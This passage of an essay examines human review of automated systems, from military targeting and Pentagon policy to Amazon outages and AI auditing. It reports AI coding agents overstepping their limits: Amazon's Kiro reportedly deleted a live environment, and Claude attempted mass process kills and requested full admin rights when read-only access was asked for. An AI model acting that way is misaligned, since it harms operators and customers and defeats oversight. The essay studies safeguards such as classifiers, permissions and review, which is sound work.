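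According to these officers, staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people early in the war and found that about 90% belonged to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One senior officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day. To confirm a junior target's identity, officers checked only that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. In the English text, excerpted by Longreads (2024), a source says people often served only as a "rubber stamp".

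If this account is right, the check would miss every man marked by mistake, because it could catch an error only if Lavender had marked a woman. The officers said the men wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who had been given a militant's old phone. An error rate of 10% among 37,000 people would mean about 3,700 wrongly marked, though the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. The true rate could have been higher, because the officers said the army lowered the required score on days when it had too few targets.

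Lack of time doesn't fully explain such short reviews, since fifty targets at 20 seconds each take only 17 minutes. The officers described constant pressure from their superiors to produce more targets, and a belief that junior militants weren't worth an analyst's time. By their account, the army had measured the error rate and accepted it, so a warning about automation bias would have changed little. The senior officer defended the system because he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a reason to distrust judgments made in anger, but the army could have had someone else examine the evidence.

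The IDF, Israel's military, denies the central claims. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. Under its directives, analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Its procedures also require an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians.

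Both accounts describe software that organises intelligence about suspected militants. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the military doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The accounts contradict each other on whether the software predicted who was a militant and whether the army let officers skip the independent examination.

Neither side has published enough evidence to settle this. The military's reply describes what its rules require, not how long officers spent on each target. The accounts of six anonymous officers can't establish how every unit worked either. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders can't fully judge the reports without access to the military's systems. Logs of the time spent on each target and the reasons for each rejection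 would resolve much of the dispute about human review.

### An experiment on identifying aircraft

The Army taught Patriot crews to trust their system, and the Israeli officers say they had permission to trust theirs. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people trust AI advice without such instructions. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could receive advice from a human or an AI system, which the researchers described as highly competent or less so.

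People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. People's responses also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

This may help explain why Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no extra deference to algorithms in the Netherlands. If some participants trust AI too much and others too little, the two groups can cancel out in the average. The result also suggests caution about short training courses, which might make operators confident before they learn when the system fails. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, so they didn't test the effect of a course. Their participants were also members of the public answering a survey, without pressure from a commander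 or the threat of an incoming missile.

### What American policy requires

American policy doesn't require a person to approve every target. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The 2023 text permits such weapons, but most need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Some systems that protect bases and ships from sudden or mass attacks don't need this approval.

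The human judgment can therefore come long before a shot, when officials approve the design or a commander decides where to switch the weapon on. This flexibility is useful against a mass missile attack, but the directive doesn't define "appropriate" and, like Article 14 of the EU AI Act, sets no minimum review time or catch rate. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which may engage only targets that an operator has selected. An operator who accepted a computer's suggestion after 20 seconds would arguably have selected the target.

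For about 20 years, air defence systems such as Patriot had to operate under a similar rule, "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined. In Hawley's experience, the rule had little influence on how the Army developed or used these systems, and officials considered it satisfied if there was "a warm body at the system's control station".

The directive is also a department policy, not a law, so the defence secretary can change it without asking Congress. That made it a weak guarantee for a company that wanted its model kept out of autonomous weapons.

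### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over who may require a human decision. Anthropic already let the military use Claude for weapons development, intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). But its contract terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

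Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from the court's opinion. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

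PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Anthropic defended the weapons restriction by arguing that current frontier models aren't reliable enough to select and engage targets without a human. The department replied that commanders must be able to rely on a model for any lawful task. Claude had refused some government requests, including ones about threat assessments and intercepted descriptions of violence. Anthropic had also raised concerns about Claude's use in an overseas operation, which media reports in the court record identify as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the court's point about the operation concerned the contract and Claude's reliability, not whether anyone had checked Claude's output.

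Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic in a case about a law on "adversary" threats. She found that the government had no basis to believe the company would sabotage its model, and that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

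On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department, under a procurement law that covers "any person" who might manipulate a system's operation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, even if it does so "with noble intentions". Because the company could enforce its contract through training, the department could reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds restrictions into its product. Anthropic disagreed with the decision and said it was considering further review.

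The rulings concern the government's power to exclude a supplier and leave open whether a person should approve each target. On that question, the department and Anthropic each have a good argument against the other. A company is answerable to its owners and may know little about a military operation, so its objections could leave soldiers without a tool they were relying on. The under secretary Emil Michael made this argument when he welcomed the ruling, saying that no private company would now "insert their opinions in the chain of command". But under a contract for any lawful use, the main protection would be the department's own directive, which it can rewrite. Anthropic's restriction would have stayed in the contract even if the directive changed.

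Anthropic's term also has a weakness that the lawsuits didn't test. It rules out fully autonomous weapons, but a weapon might still comply if a person approves each of Claude's suggestions after 20 seconds. The term requires somebody to be there, as many of the policies in Green's survey do, but it doesn't require that person to catch mistakes.

### How far the caseworker comparison goes

The Polish counsellor is a useful comparison because the counsellor's job was to approve a computer's classification of a person. The last column below relies on Abraham's sources, whose account the Israeli military disputes.

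| | Polish counsellor | Patriot crew that hit the Tornado | Lavender reviewer (alleged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer could see | An interview and a profile | A missile symbol and no reply to a signal | A marked name, with no duty to read the intelligence |
| Time and skill | About four minutes per interview | About one minute, with little training on false alarms | About 20 seconds |
| Cost of refusing | A written justification | Possible death if the missile was real | Fewer targets for superiors who wanted more |
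| Record of refusals | 0.58% of profiles changed | Unknown | Rejected women; no known count |
| Use of the approval afterwards | Decided which help a person could seek | Investigators cleared the crew | The military cites analysts' checks in its defence |

The alleged Lavender review is the closest match to the Polish case. In both, a score classifies large numbers of people, the reviewer has little time for each, and accepting the result is easier than questioning it. Feedback is also poor in both, since neither a man killed by mistake nor a Polish jobseeker could appeal. But the Israeli officers say the army knew its error rate and went ahead, whereas the Polish ministry never measured its own.

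The Patriot crew had less in common with the counsellor. They faced a rare event and a threat to their own lives, and their mistake soon became known. But like the counsellor, they lacked independent information and worked for an organisation that made agreeing with the computer the normal response. These conditions seem to matter even when the reviewer has strong reasons to pay attention.

Militaries can plant test cases more easily than welfare agencies can, for example by putting known friendly aircraft into an exercise or known civilians on a simulated target list. Hawley reports that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. Crews who know what is coming in an exercise will therefore probably catch more errors than they would in war.

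## Human approval of AI changes to cloud, power and water systems

Engineers can usually hold back a change to a cloud network until a colleague has reviewed it, unlike a Patriot crew, which had about a minute to judge a symbol on a screen. Amazon asked for more such reviews after outages in late 2025 and early 2026. Press reports linked some of the outages to AI coding tools, while Amazon blamed access settings and user error.

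### The Amazon outages

In mid-December 2025, an outage hit Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, by Jacobs, reports that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a live system without human intervention. The agent chose to delete the system's environment and rebuild it, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. This account comes from unnamed sources cited by the Financial Times.

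The system was Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. Amazon replied that the event affected one of its 39 geographic regions and that no customer had asked about it. It blamed "misconfigured access controls" and argued that any developer tool, or manual work, could have caused the same problem. The access controls and the agent can both have contributed, since the settings allowed the deletion and the agent chose it.

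The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the AI tools reportedly had operator-level permissions and that no rule required a colleague to review their changes. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon said that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action", but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". That leaves open whether the engineer approved the deletion or the agent didn't need approval.

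Employees also described an earlier outage involving Q Developer, another Amazon coding tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". But The Decoder reports that Amazon had also said the second incident didn't touch a "customer facing AWS service", so there may have been an incident in an internal system.

The more expensive failures hit Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that Amazon lost about 120,000 orders to wrong delivery times on 2 March and another 6.3 million to an outage on 5 March. During the outage, shoppers couldn't check out or see prices for about six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, counts four severe incidents that week. An internal document at first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in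 a longer pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before managers met to discuss it.

Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to accept when the tool supplied the advice. Amazon's other explanation, that its systems had let one mistake spread further than it should have, is more useful.

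### What the new rules cover

Amazon seems to have responded with three measures, though it says one of them never existed. The press often described the response as a single sign-off rule for AI-written code.

| Measure | Where it applies | What it requires | Amazon's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | AWS | A colleague's review for access to live systems | Confirmed |
| Senior sign-off | Retail | A senior engineer's approval of AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | Denied |
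| 90-day "code safety reset" | About 335 critical retail systems | Two reviews, written documentation and automated checks | Reported from internal documents |

*Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, in The Decoder, relays the Financial Times's report of the sign-off rule. Amazon told Canadian Occupational Safety that it was inaccurate to say every AI-generated code change needs senior approval. This denial is compatible with the reset, which NDTV says requires two reviews before deployment, because the reset covers critical changes whether a person or AI wrote them.

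A rule for all critical changes is also the better design. If only AI-assisted work needed a signature, an engineer in a hurry would have a reason not to disclose using AI. The engineer who followed the outdated wiki might not have counted as using AI. Amazon reportedly wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week, so an AI-only rule would have sent a large part of their work to the senior engineers anyway. Those engineers may have had little time for reviews, since the company announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts between October and January.

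### What a senior engineer can check

A senior engineer who reviews a change sees the edited lines and a description of their purpose. The engineer can spot some faults from these, but finding others takes hours of investigation.

| Part of the change | Quick to check | Slow to check |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Whether the edited lines match the description | How they behave under heavy traffic or with unusual data |
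| Permissions | Whether the change requests an obviously excessive role | Everything the account can do once several access rules combine |
| Systems it reaches | The services named in the change | Other services that depend on them |
| Means of undoing it | Whether a plan exists | Whether the plan works, which takes a rehearsal |

A senior engineer would probably have stopped Kiro's deletion if someone had shown them the plan in plain words, because deleting a live environment is obviously alarming. But reading the code wouldn't have revealed the misconfigured role, which belonged to the engineer's account. In the wiki case, the reviewer would have needed to know the page was out of date to catch the mistake. A colleague who had learned the system from the same page might have confidently approved it.

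Software can take over some of the slow work. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) presents an AWS technique that combines AI with mathematical reasoning to find rare bugs in open-source software. This could spare a reviewer some of the work in the first row, but finding bugs in code doesn't establish whether an account has more access than its owner needs.

### Measuring the effect

The reports on the reset and Amazon's replies date from the reset's first days, so they can't show whether outages fell. A simple before-and-after count would also be misleading, because four severe incidents in one week is unusual even for a bad quarter, and the following weeks would probably have been calmer even without a new rule.

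Slower work also reduces outages on its own. Suppose engineers make 1,000 changes a week and four of them cause an outage. If two reviews slow them down to 500 changes, outages fall to about two a week even if the reviewers catch nothing. The rate would still be four outages per 1,000 changes, and Amazon would need that rate to tell whether review improved the changes or only delayed them. It could also compare the 335 systems with similar ones outside the reset, or plant faulty changes among the real ones, as Anthropic's vendor did with dangerous commands.

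Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers in November to put results for customers ahead of how much AI the engineers use. The change may weaken one motive for careless use of the tools, but it doesn't show what effect the reviews have.

### Power and water systems

A failed water treatment plant can release untreated water, a different kind of harm from the orders lost when a shopping site fails. In 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, together representing seven countries, published voluntary guidance called *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the gates of a dam or the pumps of a waterworks.

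The agencies want operators and engineers involved in decisions about critical operations, in ways that depend on the system. If the AI only recommends something, such as when to service a pump, staff can put the recommendation through the plant's existing process for approving changes. The agencies are more cautious about AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before an operator notices it. If AI rewrites the control logic (for example, the instructions for when to open a valve), they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the system's state as triggers for a person to step in.

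An operator under this arrangement would receive fewer requests than a programmer who approves every command, and each request would come with a reason to look closely. The second sensor matters most because it gives the operator evidence that the AI hasn't processed, like the radar stations that American officers called during the false alarm of 1979. A badly chosen threshold, though, would leave the operator unaware of the problem.

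CISA and its partners don't assume that the operator will always be reliable. They warn that false alarms distract people and increase their mental load, and that operators who depend on AI may miss what it misses and lose the skill to run equipment manually. They therefore ask for several fallbacks:

- a record of a known good state, so that staff can tell when to restore the system from a backup
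- performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to control without AI
- a way to bypass or replace the AI system if it fails
- emergency plans that cover both AI failures and attacks on the AI

Returning to non-AI control still requires people who can run the plant. The agencies list maintaining operators' skills among the benefits of human involvement, and this is a good reason to have operators make decisions regularly even if the AI makes fewer mistakes. They also list increased trust in the AI system, but that is a benefit only if the operators' review justifies the trust.

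### Anthropic's advice to review production changes

Anthropic advises people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on. In the same announcement, Anthropic reports the experiment in which testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and an automated classifier caught 89%.

The announcement also describes a case inside the company that seems to favour the classifier. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its software. It had also queued deletions that would have taken down hundreds of graphics processors during training jobs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. In another case, the classifier flagged Claude's choice of a role with full administrative control of the cloud account when someone had asked for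 read-only access to billing data.

Anthropic recommends a human reviewer for these changes. A person might well have missed the mass shutdown, since the testers did worst late in long sessions. But Anthropic chose to publish successes, and the classifier had missed some real cases in the March test.

The advice and the study can both be right, because they concern different reviewers. The testers answered routine prompts on a project that wasn't theirs, while Anthropic's advice is for someone who knows the system, has picked out a few changes in advance and will have to repair any damage. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes such a person, Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto. He normally leaves approval to the classifier, but he checks each action by hand when a session touches live cloud infrastructure. He bases the choice on how much time he would save, how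 likely a mistake is and "how catastrophic that would be". The article is a customer story on Anthropic's blog, so it is evidence that some engineers work this way but not of how many errors they catch.

Switching to manual approval, as advised, can also remove a protection, because the user loses the classifier and any broad rules take effect again. Keeping the classifier and adding a human check for the few changes that matter most would be safer. Vorwerck mentions an engineer at Garner Health who set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, and a team could presumably do something similar for production changes.

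### Limits that work without approval

Neither Kiro nor Claude could have attempted such a large deletion if its account had lacked permission to delete so much. Narrow permissions work even when nobody is paying attention. At the robotics company Nuro, engineers block the most dangerous commands outright, including those that delete a folder and its contents. Gusto routes its agents' connections to other tools through a proxy that inspects requests. Blocking a command is weaker than withholding permission, though, because an agent may get the same result with a different command, while an account without permission to delete a database can't delete it with any command.

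Setting permissions also requires judgment, but someone exercises it beforehand, with time to think. That person can still get it wrong, as Amazon's misconfigured role shows. However, a team can test a permission by attempting the forbidden action on a copy of the system, which is far easier than finding out how often a tired reviewer would refuse it.

Staged rollout limits the damage from mistakes that reviewers miss. Engineers apply a change to a small part of the system first and extend it only if nothing breaks. With automatic rollback, software restores the previous version when errors exceed a set level. Amazon reportedly lost 6.3 million orders in six hours during the outage of 5 March, or about 17,500 a minute. If the fault had reached 1% of the site for ten minutes before a rollback, and losses had been proportional, Amazon would have lost about 1,750 orders.

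A reviewer would have to catch 99.97% of such faults to keep the average loss that low. That figure assumes the rollback always works. If the monitoring missed one fault in ten, and those faults spread to the whole site, the average loss would be about 630,000 orders, roughly the same as with a reviewer who caught 90%. So how reliably the monitoring detects faults matters much more than whether the first stage covers 1% or 2% of the site.

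Staged rollouts and rollbacks don't help much with deletions. Deleting a database that every server shares removes it for all of them at once, and restoring the old version of a program can't bring back data that nobody copied. In a waterworks, restoring yesterday's software doesn't recover water that has already left the plant. A human decision is most useful for these irreversible actions, together with backups and narrow permissions.

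Amazon seems to have regarded extra review as a stopgap. Dave Treadwell, its senior vice president for retail technology, called the new friction temporary and promised "more durable solutions, including both deterministic and agentic safeguards", as quoted by The HR Digest. Deterministic safeguards are fixed rules that give the same answer every time, and agentic ones use AI.

Fixed limits will sometimes get in the way, especially during an outage, when an engineer may need wider access immediately to repair the system. A second engineer could approve that access for an hour, after which it would expire automatically. The second engineer would have to judge only one request, and a mistaken approval wouldn't leave the account with excessive permissions for months.

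## What it costs a reviewer to refuse and to approve

An Amazon engineer who blocks a colleague's harmless change delays some work and perhaps annoys the colleague, while one who approves a faulty change may have to explain an outage, if anyone looks up who approved it. Even an alert, competent reviewer may rubber-stamp changes if refusing them is likely to cause the reviewer more trouble than approving them.

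### The refusal threshold

Let *p* be the reviewer's estimate of the probability that an item is harmful. A reviewer who refuses a harmless item loses *r* in time, money or goodwill. A reviewer who approves a harmful item loses *a*, but only if someone traces the harm back to the approval, which happens with probability *t*.

The expected cost of refusing is (1 − *p*) × *r*, and the expected cost of approving is *p* × *t* × *a*. A reviewer who wants to keep costs down therefore refuses when

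*p* > *r* / (*r* + *ta*)

The right-hand side is the refusal threshold, the probability of harm above which the reviewer refuses. Society's threshold is based on the consequences for everyone, including harm that no one traces. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Whose costs | *r* | *a* | *t* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer, harm seldom traced | 1 | 20 | 0.1 | 1 in 3 |
| Reviewer, harm always traced | 1 | 20 | 1 | About 5% |
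| Society | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | About 0.1% |

The reviewer in the first row would approve an item with a 30% chance of being harmful, although society would want it refused at a small fraction of that risk. Tracing more harms back to the reviewer would lower the reviewer's threshold a lot. But even if every harm were traced, the threshold would still be nearly 50 times society's, because there is a limit to what one person can lose.

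The formula also assumes that a reviewer suffers nothing for a justified refusal. Often the reviewer can't prove that a refused item would have done harm, and so bears *r* for every refusal. The threshold then rises to *r* / *ta*, which is one in two for the reviewer in the first row. If *ta* is smaller than *r*, the threshold exceeds one, and the reviewer approves even an item certain to do harm. Polish counsellors, who had to justify every change but were unlikely to be blamed for accepting a wrong profile, may have been close to this position.

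A high threshold for refusing is worse when danger is rare. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only when the chance of danger is at least one in three would need to see a warning sign about 500 times as common among dangerous commands as among harmless ones. With a threshold of 5%, a sign about 50 times as common would be enough.

Looking for warning signs also takes time. Suppose approving a dangerous command would lose a programmer an eight-hour working day. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, approving blindly loses an average of about 29 seconds per prompt, so it isn't worth spending longer than that on each one, even if careful reading always revealed the danger. Some of the quick approvals that look like fatigue may therefore be a sensible use of time. If software showed the programmer only the riskier commands, and one in 20 of those was dangerous, it would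 be worth spending up to 24 minutes checking each one.

### Reviewers who refuse too much

Under the same model, reviewers refuse too often when approving is riskier for them. Drug regulators are the usual example. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified and Congress may hold hearings. If it delays a good one, patients die of a disease they already had, and few of their families know that a drug could have helped. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that Congress had often held hearings to criticise approvals, but that he could find none about a failure to approve. FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey received a presidential award in 1962 after withholding approval from thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in other countries.

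If a regulator's *r* is 1, *a* is 200 and *t* is 1, the regulator refuses any drug with more than about a 0.5% chance of being harmful. For a fatal disease with no other treatment, a harmful approval might do society only ten times as much harm as a needless refusal, so the threshold for society would be about 9%. The regulator would then refuse many drugs that patients ought to have.

Judges who decide on pretrial release face similar incentives. A judge may be in the news for releasing a defendant who then commits a violent crime, but if the judge detains someone harmless, nobody can observe how that person would have behaved. This fits Green's finding that American judges depart from risk scores mostly to detain people recommended for release, although judges who thought the scores too lenient would do the same.

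Whether reviewers err toward refusing or approving depends mainly on who loses from delay and which mistakes people can see. An AI company loses sales when it holds back a model, but a regulator loses none when a drug is late. These conditions can change. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to show the harm delay was causing, and the agency widened access to experimental drugs.

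Moving the decision on a frontier model from its developer to a government agency could therefore replace a bias toward release with a bias toward refusal. The public would blame the agency for an attack that used a model it had approved, but would seldom blame it for a medical discovery that came a year late. If a harmful approval really does 1,000 times as much damage as a needless refusal, it is better for the agency to be too cautious than too lenient. Too much caution is probably the worse mistake when a model adds little to what is already on sale.

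### What delay costs an AI company

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, the document it gave them before selling shares, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained rivals, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. More than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter reported there came from models less than six months old. Wang and Soni reported that in an earlier draft of the prospectus, Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier.

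thezvi gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. If 80% of that came from recent models, those models brought in about $6 billion every six weeks. Launching a model six weeks late would cost much less than that, because most customers would keep using the existing ones. The loss would be larger if a rival had something better to offer. Anthropic has American rivals a few months away, and Amodei thinks Chinese developers are rarely more than six to 12 months behind, WPXI reports. Anthropic has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay however its business does.

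In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. If so, the company sometimes refuses even when *r* is high. But he is describing his own decisions, and his examples can't show how often the company considered a costly refusal and decided against it.

Part of the cost of a refusal falls on employees who own shares. An adviser with $2 million in company stock loses $100,000 if a refusal lowers the price by 5%, even if the refusal was right. The people who run tests and write the safety reports may have the same financial interest in approval as the executive who signs, while an outside reviewer without shares would not.

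Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, describes pressure from shareholders to make a profit. But shareholders have less power over Anthropic than over most public companies. According to thezvi, the founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside investors can't outvote them over a delay. The company also had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it can afford to wait, even if waiting lowers the value of the founders' own shares.

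A harmful approval is also costly. Anthropic warned that it could be sued over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a further warning that "no single insurer" could cover a catastrophic incident, and that the whole insurance industry might not be able to either. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so the victims or the public bear any cost beyond that.

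Suppose a needless delay costs a company $3 billion and there is an even chance that people trace a harm to its model. If the harm would cost the company $30 billion, it can expect to lose less by delaying once the chance of harm exceeds 3 / (3 + 15), or about 17%. If the harm would destroy a company worth $1.3 trillion, that threshold is about 0.5%. Self-interest could therefore make a developer fairly careful about disasters that would ruin it, but much less careful about serious harm that it would survive.

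Competition weakens this protection. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic expects a major incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and regulation on the whole industry. A careless company would then shift some of the harm from its mistake onto careful rivals, however many of their own models those rivals held back.

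Refusing can benefit a company. Amodei argues that responsible practices attract job candidates, and says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says customers sometimes respond similarly. An existing product can also make refusing easier, as GPT-6 Astra did when OpenAI held back its successor.

### Anthropic's share price on the day of the delay

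Anthropic's shares rose on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the pretraining delay and the release pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they were up about 7% when the market opened. They closed up 15.9% at $106.45, a gain of roughly $200 billion for a company worth around $1.3 trillion. This suggests that investors don't always punish caution.

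One day's price is still weak evidence that delay costs little. Investors already knew part of the news from Anthropic's October filing. Nolan reports unconfirmed rumours over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in using AI to break encryption. Some buyers may have been reacting to those rumours, or may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be unusually powerful.

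OpenAI also published a post a few hours after Amodei's essay, probably while the market was still open. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model. A delay puts Anthropic at less of a disadvantage if its main rival is also waiting.

The shares had been trading for only seven days, and their price had been moving sharply without any such announcement. According to Scripps News, the company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day and then settled at around $1.3 trillion. A fairer test would compare the company's share price movements after many delays with those of other AI shares on the same days, but there have been too few delays for that. The rise may still affect later decisions, because the model depends on the cost an executive expects when deciding.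 Someone who has seen the price rise after one delay may be less afraid of the next.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Changing who hires and pays a reviewer can change what the reviewer reports. The best evidence is an experiment in Gujarat, India, by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

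Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have their pollution audited every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the client (a high *r* in the model). Auditors who reported false readings were seldom caught (a low *t*).

The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In one group, the plants went on hiring their own auditors. In the other, the researchers made several changes together:

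- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, so the plants no longer controlled the money.
- They sent other technical staff to repeat some of the readings soon afterwards, a procedure called a back-check.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant.

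The plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction. More honest reports would have achieved little if nobody had acted on them. The auditors couldn't close a plant, but the state regulator could penalise plants that broke the limits, and owners had reason to think it would now learn about the worst violations.

Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Central payment might have achieved little if nobody had checked the readings. The fixed fee also covered the cost of measuring properly, which some plants had not been paying. A second team can repeat a smoke reading within days, but experts can disagree about whether an AI model is safe even when they have the same test results.

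### Who hires the reviewers of AI companies

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work within an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with them, and OpenAI has signed agreements with four organisations. Embedded evaluators can see far more than outsiders who test a finished product. But the companies chose them, as the Gujarat plants chose their auditors, and no law prevents a company from letting an agreement lapse.

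An evaluator can depend on a company without taking its money. METR, which reviewed Anthropic at the company's invitation, has in the past declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations but accepted free access to models and computing credits. Declining payment removes the fee as a motive for leniency, but access is still valuable to an organisation that studies frontier models, and a company can withdraw it after a harsh report. The risk of losing access is part of the evaluator's *r*. A contract that guaranteed access for several years, whatever the evaluator found, would reduce that risk.

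The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers more companies. Six signed it with President Trump, and the Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so each company presumably chooses and pays its own auditor and can replace it. The auditor has some protection if the board committee makes these decisions instead of the executives who want to launch the model, but the committee still owes its duties to the company. On its own, the accord resembles the old system in Gujarat more than the reformed one.

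Illinois's audit law goes further by requiring audits, so a developer can't avoid them by dropping a promise. But the audits in Gujarat were compulsory too, and most of the plants that broke the particulate limit still passed. The law's effect will depend heavily on who appoints the auditor. If developers may choose their auditors and replace them after a bad report, auditors will have much the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's had. Liability for false reports would help, as long as someone repeats enough of the work to discover them.

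Amodei's proposal for testing by government agencies or licensed organisations comes closer to the reformed system. A federal agency would not depend on the developer for its fees or its next contract. Licensed organisations might, because a licence alone wouldn't stop developers from choosing which one to hire. Gujarat's auditors also needed official certification, but it didn't keep them honest.

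In a version closer to the experiment, the regulator would choose an auditor from the licensed organisations and pay it from a levy on all developers. Only the regulator could dismiss the auditor. A different team would repeat a sample of the tests, or plant a known fault in a test model and see whether the auditor found it. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, since few organisations can evaluate a frontier model and some already work with the companies. The regulator could begin with central payment and repeated tests, and assign auditors at random once enough organisations had the skills.

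## What a checkpoint does besides catching errors

In Gujarat, the audits did little good until auditors began to report violations honestly. Other reviews can be useful even if the reviewer never finds a fault, because staff have to run tests or wait for an answer before they go ahead.

### Nine reasons to involve a person

*Humans in the Loop*, a 2023 paper by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, lists nine roles that lawmakers might want a person to play in an algorithm's decisions. One person can play several at once.

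| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix results that are wrong, biased or unsuited to the case | A doctor notices that the software assumes a blood transfusion the patient would refuse |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A pilot takes the controls when the autopilot puts the plane into a dive |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | A judge explains the length of a prison sentence |
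| Dignitary | Treat the affected person as more than data | An official listens to someone before deciding their case |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | A doctor makes the final choice after software recommends a treatment |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | An official signs a form without any clear task |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A trader has to approve each high-speed trade |
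| Warm body | Keep a job | A driver stays in the cab of an automated truck |
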